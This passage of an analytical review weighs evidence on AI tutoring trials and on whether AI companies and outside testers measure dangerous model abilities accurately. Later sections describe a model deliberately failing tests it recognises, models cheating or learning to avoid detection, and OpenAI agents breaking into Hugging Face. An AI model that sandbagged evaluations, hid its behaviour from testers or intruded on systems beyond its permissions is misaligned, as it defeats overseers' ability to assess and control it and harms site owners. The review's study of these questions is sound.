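The pattern was similar for three other math products. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists published gains of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. In each study, about 5% of students used the product as much as its maker prescribed.

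If the Khan Academy figure is right for those students and the other 95.3% gained nothing, the average gain across everyone with access would be

0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 SD.

Lighter users may also have gained something, so the true average could be higher. But the 0.26 itself may be too high, because students who practise every week probably differ from their classmates in motivation or support at home, and might have learned more than them with any other product or none at all.

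Later evidence suggests that this matters. Oreopoulos and Low cite an analysis by Eames and colleagues, which compared classrooms and estimated that an hour of practice on Khan Academy raises math scores by 0.0047 SD on average. Thirty minutes a week for a 36-week school year is 18 hours, which would add

18 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.085 SD,

or about a third of the published gain. Some of the heavy users probably did more than the minimum, so part of the difference may come from extra practice.

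Random assignment avoids the problem if researchers keep every student in the analysis, including those who barely used the product. The result, called an intent-to-treat effect, reflects low use, which a school buying the product would also face.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, after OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4. The chatbot withholds answers and guides students with questions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. A foundation and research councils funded the trial. Khan Academy supplied data and advice about its platform but did not design or run the trial.

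Students who were behind in math already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software. The trial produced 6,902 results, each for one student in one term. But students in the same grade shared teachers and sessions, so the trial effectively compared only 53 groups and its estimates are imprecise.

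| Students counted | Effect over a school year (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned, first year | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Everyone assigned, second year | 0.084 | 0.041 |
| Everyone assigned, both years combined | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| Participants, second year (implied) | 0.142 | About 0.07 |

The second-year effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two years is not. A term-by-term analysis of both years also found a significant gain of 0.040 SD per term.

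Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, argues that 0.14 SD is the number that matters. Many students caught up and left the remedial sessions, yet the researchers kept counting them. Khan writes that the researchers isolated the students who stayed all year, but that is not what they did. They divided the effect for everyone by the share of time that assigned students spent in the program:

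0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14.

This standard calculation does not have the flaw Holt described, because it starts from a comparison between randomly chosen groups. But it assumes that the program stopped helping students once they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. A district that wants to predict the average gain among all the students it enrols should use 0.06 to 0.08.

Khan's point about the comparison group is stronger. In 14 of the 18 schools, students in the other grades were using rival software, so the trial measured the gain over those products rather than over no software. The program cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

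But the trial tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, and several findings suggest that the exercises produced most of the gain. Students in the second year practised for an average of 10.8 hours before their exams. Eames and colleagues estimated the gains from Khan Academy without the chatbot at 0.0047 SD per hour in an average classroom and 0.0086 SD per hour in the most efficient ones. At those rates, practice alone would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the actual gain was 0.084 SD.

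Students also made little use of the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many messages were just answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students in the program who mastered more skills made more progress, but chatting more was not associated with more progress once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

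A second experiment in the same district tested the effect of the AI separately from that of the exercises. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 students the same practice platform, with or without an AI tutor. The AI slowed students down and did not improve their overall results on a later test. The most encouraging result was for students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. With the AI, they did somewhat better on material they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant. Each student used the tutor for a single class, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a year of use.

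Exercises can produce much larger gains elsewhere. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that supervised sessions in India raised the use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week and math scores by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The paper attributes the gains to how the sessions were organised, such as protected practice time, and not to the technology. The same product can thus have a small effect in one school system and a large one in another, so any single number on a company's website is a poor forecast.

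### Google's trials and a claim of doubled learning

In 2025, Google and the online math platform Eedi tested LearnLM, Google's model adapted for teaching, on 165 students in five British schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, Eedi opened a chat. The researchers randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the messages or LearnLM to draft them. Students with AI-drafted messages did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, and did better on new topics.

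However, an expert tutor checked every AI message before sending it, and Eedi presented the tutor to students as human. The trial supports the claim that LearnLM can draft a good tutor's messages, but not that students would learn as much from LearnLM alone or keep talking to a tutor they knew was a machine. The chat also opened automatically, so students did not have to seek help as they did with Khanmigo.

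Google's second trial was larger and closer to ordinary teaching. Google and an organisation called Fab AI tested Gemini Guided Learning on 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used the tool in half their math lessons, with students working in pairs, and scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with standard lessons. Dividing by 1.7 would leave about 0.15 SD, but no independent trial of the same program exists to check that discount. Students who were already stronger at math gained more. The lessons also included class discussions and objectives set by the teacher, so some of the gain may not come from the AI.

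The best-known claim of doubled learning comes from Harvard. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Students gained roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards.

"Doubled" can describe a large effect or a modest one. Suppose one group improves from 50 to 55 points on a test and the other from 50 to 60. The second group's gain is twice as large, but the groups differ by 5 points, which is an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.50 if it is 10. The Harvard result is good evidence about those two lessons, but it isn't a reason to expect a school's students to learn twice as much in a year. Harvard students are unusually capable, and nobody had to persuade them to use the tutor week after week.

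### When better practice scores mean less learning

A company may also mistake a student's performance with AI for learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye, who practised math in four 90-minute sessions. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without it, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students who used a second version of the chatbot, which withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance, did not score lower on the exam.

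If the researchers had stopped after the practice sessions, they would have reported that both chatbots helped. Any claim based on homework grades, completed exercises or students' own impressions has the same weakness.

Withholding answers does not always help, though. In a 2026 trial by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students did better on a later test when a chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Unlike the American chatbot, the Turkish one had guidance written by teachers, so the quality of the hints may matter more than whether the tutor withholds the answer.

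AI can also help human tutors, as Tutor CoPilot does by suggesting replies while they teach. In a two-month trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American students from schools in poorer areas, it raised the share of students who mastered a lesson's topic by four percentage points. The least experienced tutors improved most. The trial measured mastery of individual topics, so it doesn't show how much students would gain on an end-of-year exam.

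*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) cites emerging research suggesting that a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. But that involvement isn't enough on its own. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment with a reading program in which human tutors got students to use the AI more, but achievement did not rise.

### How much researchers know

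Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection that held 1,686 papers by the end of June. Only 52 of the studies reviewed, about 3% of the collection, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the other papers did not try to measure it. Of the 868 added since the previous review, 201 tried, and 32 of those met the standard. A language model did the first screening, so it may have rejected some good studies.

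The review found that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does their work, although neither use improves learning consistently. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when they learned no more. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, and most of the others involved college students. Some studies found gains that lasted up to a week, but there is no evidence yet that they last much longer. The review's list does not include the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, which came out in August, or the Harvard physics study.

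Meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one average, may be no more reliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on another review, which judged that recent meta-analyses favorable to AI in education were fatally flawed. Averaging can't make up for weak studies or for trials that companies never published.

### Which claims failed, held up or remain untested

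Khan's prediction failed for the first version of Khanmigo. For students who took part all year, even the top of the confidence interval is below 0.3 SD, far short of two SD. Khan acknowledged the disappointment before the trial came out, saying in an interview in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." Students rarely engaged with Khanmigo, so the trial is not evidence that it taught badly when they did.

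Narrower claims have held up better. Supervised practice on Khan Academy raised math scores in Tennessee and India. Tutor CoPilot improved human tutors' results, and LearnLM's drafts were good enough for expert tutors to use. The evidence for Google's tools is weaker than it looks, because the company helped run both trials.

The evidence for Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing lessons, depends on which test is used. In a study of 2,771 sixth-graders, its users scored 10.5 points higher than a comparison group on the Texas state test, but no better on MAP, a test that many American schools use. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

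In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan now says the redesigned Khanmigo is far more effective because it joins in during practice instead of waiting for questions. The Tennessee trial ended before districts got the redesign, so it did not test this claim. A smaller change in January 2026, which made the chat window open by itself, produced no detectable increase in messages. Khan also points to math gains among Khan Academy users in Newark, New Jersey, but his post gives no comparison group, so the students might have improved anyway.

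The Tennessee result still needs to be checked against a different test. Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to choose their exercises, and the researchers also used MAP to measure progress, so the practice may have matched that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state math exam as a second main outcome, but its results were not ready when they published in August.

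## Do companies understate abilities that would count against release?

A large effect is good news for the maker of an AI tutor. But a company has a reason to prefer a low score when it tests its own model for the ability to break into networks, help someone make a biological weapon or speed up AI research, because a high score may oblige it to add costly safeguards or delay the release.

A low score is not proof of bad faith, however, because weak elicitation also produces low scores. Success on a test usually shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the tester gave it too little computation, too few attempts or a poor harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Suppose a model can take over a practice network in 30% of attempts. A tester who gives it three attempts will see nothing but failures

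0.7³ ≈ 34%

of the time, and could honestly report that the model never succeeded. A real attacker can keep trying. At a launch, a company that publishes only its best run exaggerates how reliable the model is. In a risk report, the best run is closer to what readers need to know.

### Anthropic's August risk report

The best-documented case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that models gain as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. For the second to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the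 doubling, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

Meeting the threshold does not stop releases. Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work, watching for security threats from staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. These measures take money and attention, so the company has some reason to prefer a figure below two, but less reason than it would have if the threshold forced it to pause.

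In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had access to. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

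The public statement was accurate if 1.97 was right, but nobody can measure research progress to within 0.03. If the standard error was 0.3 and the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was

1 − Φ((2 − 1.97) / 0.3) ≈ 46%.

Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would reduce that chance somewhat. Even so, METR was right that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

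METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The public version therefore made a close judgment look clearer than it was, though the judgment may well have been correct.

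According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in the report, though neither went above "low". It also disclosed that its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models already scored close to the maximum. Saturated tests can't register further improvement, so they understate ability even if everyone involved is honest.

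METR had criticised the previous report, from February, more harshly. Anthropic had based its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. The argument also did not address the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, which became the main issue within months. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic, but an error in a single answer could easily be accidental.

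### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR then looked at the question directly, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

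Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares METR's estimates with Anthropic's own, which may use a different baseline period.

| Estimate | Pace of progress (earlier pace = 1) |
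|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's later system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

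Anthropic's system cards gave lower figures partly because of which models they covered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump and an otherwise steady pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who plot released models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late, even if every published score is correct.

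The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that the scores of its older models may be too low. If the older scores are too low, recent progress would look faster than it is. For example, if a model scored 136 on an index when it should have scored 140, and its successor correctly scored 154 a year later, the gain would appear to be 18 points instead of 14. A steady pace would then look like an acceleration of almost 30%.

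The baseline also matters. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress with the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline includes a stretch that may have been slow for Anthropic. If that fastest sustained pace was 20% above METR's baseline, progress at twice METR's baseline would be only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times the policy's baseline.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If 80% applies on a multiplicative scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure, which helped move its forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to 2027. METR's uncertainty about both the acceleration and its cause therefore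 also applies to that forecast.

### Why employees' own estimates were so much higher

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its trial with open-source programmers had already shown that people can feel faster when they are slower.

The two figures do not contradict each other, though, because they measure different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, shows how they could fit together. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training computation. If each supplies half the growth and only the methods speed up, they must advance three times as fast for the total to double:

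0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress depends on the square root of each. Tripling progress without extra computation then requires nine (3²) times as much work from researchers. She puts the current figure at around ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

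Each step depends on an assumption, so the match with the employees' 12 may be a coincidence. But the derivation shows why a company can't use a survey of personal productivity to decide whether it has reached a threshold for overall progress. METR's own researchers disagree about this conversion. One of them, Kwa, argues that the speed-up for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly already above two in the second quarter of 2026.

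### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the finding significant, but notes that most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

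Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason for them is credible, because a competitor could use a description of what makes training faster, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the redacted text.

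Two facts suggest that Anthropic acted in good faith. It gave METR more access than METR had expected, and it let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own. The redactions removed the reasons for the estimate of two but left the estimate in.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On October 26, when it filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A system card dated November 9 states, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. This is compatible with the November 10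 statement, which concerns where research is heading rather than a single model.

Zinner argues that it is sensible to count expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. Counting them also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic always delays bad news, since the company could have waited for firmer data. But the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so the determination is even harder to check than the August figure.

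A company also has different incentives when writing a share prospectus than when writing a risk report. Investors may welcome faster research, and the company can be sued if it leaves out a serious risk. Anthropic may have changed its mind as evidence accumulated, or METR's publication five days earlier may have influenced it. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview

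Anthropic made a strong claim about cybersecurity when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, calling the model too powerful for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Others simulated multi-step attacks on a whole network.

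Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It took over the entire network in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on the blog AppSec Adventures.

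Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, takes these results as support for Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. That is fair, but AISI used its own challenges and did not repeat Anthropic's tests, so the results agree in direction but don't show whether any particular company score was a few points too high or too low. A high hacking score also has commercial value, because security teams want a model that can find flaws before attackers do, so the usual incentive to understate a dangerous ability may be weak in this field.

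The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the networks in AISI's simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. The result shows what the model can do against a weakly defended network, but the model may do worse against a company that is watching for intruders.

Limits on computation bias results downwards. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the same corporate attack when it could use 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 got the full improvement, it reached

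9.8 × 1.59 ≈ 15.6 steps,

which matches the average of 16 that AISI later reported. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have concluded that the model got less than a third of the way through the attack, when it could get about halfway. AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Its work in June 2026 also found that scores rise with the computation allowed.

Two testers who use the same model and tasks can reach different conclusions about how dangerous the model is because one has more money to spend. This affects outsiders at least as much as companies, since a company can run its own model at cost. Willison cites the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders need to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will.

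The following month, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

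AISI had no product to protect, but it has also underestimated models' abilities, so an underestimate doesn't need a commercial motive. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate gives 2.8-fold growth and the second gives 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

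### Written plans and laboratory work

In biology, an outside test found less danger than a company's test had suggested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In one of the company's tests, participants wrote plans, which experts scored. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

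In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead measured what novices could do in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without language models from mid-2025. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was far from statistically significant.

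The two results are compatible because Anthropic's test assessed written plans, while the trial assessed laboratory work. A plan mostly requires knowledge, which a model can supply to a novice. Laboratory work also requires steady hands, patience and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Because the trial tested these skills too, it came closer than Anthropic's test to measuring the actual danger.

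However, the trial does not rule out that models help. Only nine people completed the core set, so the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from about 9 points lower with a model to 6 points higher. A 6-point increase would nearly double the success rate. On one task, growing cells, 69% of participants with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but this gap could be due to chance. The models that participants used are also more than a year old.

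Anthropic's caution still looks reasonable. Its decision depended on whether it could rule out a serious harm, and a test of written plans can reveal warning signs and costs less than a laboratory trial with 153 people. A forecaster estimating how many novices would succeed should put more weight on the trial.

### Models that notice they are in a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In April 2026, Meta reported that its model Muse Spark remarked on being tested far more often during public tests than during Meta's internal ones. Public tests may be easier to recognise because their questions or formats appear in training data.

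A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, or behave better than it otherwise would. An invented example shows the possible effect on a score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 40% of public tasks and 5% of internal ones. Its scores will be

0.60 × (1 − 0.40) = 36% on public tasks, and
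0.60 × (1 − 0.05) = 57% on internal tasks.

An outsider using the public tasks would report a score 21 points below the company's, and the outsider's score would be less accurate. If the company also used the public tasks, the two scores would match but both would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, the public tests would measure a rate of 3%.

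Test awareness can also accompany higher scores. A model may recognise a question because it saw the answer in training, and this contamination would raise its public score. Meta's result therefore shows that public and internal tests may differ in a way neither side intended, but not which side's numbers are too low. Counting remarks also gives only a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

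Testers can look for deliberate failure in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing and the company lets outsiders read it. METR (2026) also raised concerns about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

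### Is there a consistent direction of error?

The evidence does not show that companies consistently understate dangerous abilities. Anthropic's public wording on research speed was more reassuring than its private evidence, but its claims about Mythos Preview's hacking matched the direction of AISI's results, and its biology test suggested more danger than the laboratory trial did. These three comparisons all involve one company and are far too few to estimate an average gap like the one for benchmark scores.

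Test methods themselves more clearly tend to underestimate abilities. Saturated tests, small token budgets, too few attempts and a focus on released models all make abilities look smaller, whether companies or outsiders run the tests. Tests that are easier than the real task, such as those that ask only for written plans or use undefended networks, make abilities look greater.

An intentional understatement would also be harder to find than an inflated launch score. Outsiders found the gap in Anthropic's August report because METR could read the private version. Without that access, they would have seen only a statement that the speed-up was below two, with nothing to contradict it. So the lack of similar cases at other companies is weak evidence that those companies report dangerous abilities more fully.

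## How independent are the outside testers?

Outside testers often depend on the companies they check. METR, for example, depended on Anthropic for access to the company's private report. A company may pay for the test, approve the report, control access to the model or employ the people who answer the tester's questions. This can limit what outsiders measure and publish, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

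### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

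Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 launch in December. It then added a one-sentence footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, with no mention of who owned the problems or could see them. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many did not learn until after the launch who had paid for them. Most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a forum post that The Decoder cites.

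Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. The contract only partly excuses the lack of openness, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

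Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score for o3 but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it without a test on this held-out set. The protection is incomplete, since OpenAI still receives the problems themselves and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. For a model that solves about 25% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 is

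√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

An unfair advantage would have to exceed about 13 points, more than half of o3's claimed score, to stand out from chance.

Epoch AI's later results suggest that the money did not buy favourable treatment. Within days of o3's release, Epoch AI published a score for the model far below OpenAI's. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 13 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's access to the problems could still help its models, even if Epoch AI runs every test fairly.

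### OpenAI's approval of METR's post

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the tests before publication. Communications staff look after a company's image, so their review may have covered more than trade secrets.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation for confidential information, not its conclusions about safety. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that rested only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

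In return, METR got much more than a customer would. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to using OpenAI's coding harness. It also answered a questionnaire about risks and described cases where the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found those cases somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports open misbehaviour would probably notice worse. METR added that if later models appear to behave better, outsiders will need deep access to internal systems to tell whether those models have only learned to avoid detection.

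The published post was unflattering to OpenAI, so the approval process clearly did not remove all bad news. Unpublished reports are harder to assess. Suppose testers find a serious problem in 20 of every 100 assessments, and companies block half of those 20 reports. Readers will see 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem, and will put the rate at about 11% instead of 20%, even if every published report is accurate. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has blocked a METR report, but readers might not know if it had.

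A company can also restrict which records a tester sees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the benchmark-hosting site Hugging Face. It let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the review and allowed data from only one week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. Blumenthal was arguing for his own bill on mandatory audits, and he asked OpenAI to confirm or deny the restriction. If the account is right, METR and Redwood could not have found the full extent of the agents' activity in the records they had.

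### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Even testers who can publish without anyone's approval may be unable to reach the model they want to test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or building AI models, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The programming interface that most testers use returned a refusal, and the tester could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

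Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the score was 93.18%, and with refusals counted as failures it was 55.56%. The gap of 37.6 points consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 had refused, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered the other 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between

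55.56 / (100 − 37.62) ≈ 89%

and 100%. The low score reflects refusals, not ignorance. But the high score doesn't belong to Fable 5 alone either, since another model handled about two questions in five.

A developer who turns on the fallback can expect roughly the higher score, but one who builds a chemistry tool without it will see many refusals. Neither score measures the full ability of the underlying model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. The filters also cover the subjects where outsiders would most want to test for dangerous abilities.

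The problem was small for most other purposes. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, whereas Anthropic's figure was under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because science questions are probably more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports that the model, with the fallback on, ranked first on every coding benchmark for which it had a score.

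ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private puzzles. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, while ARC Prize requires companies to keep none of its data.

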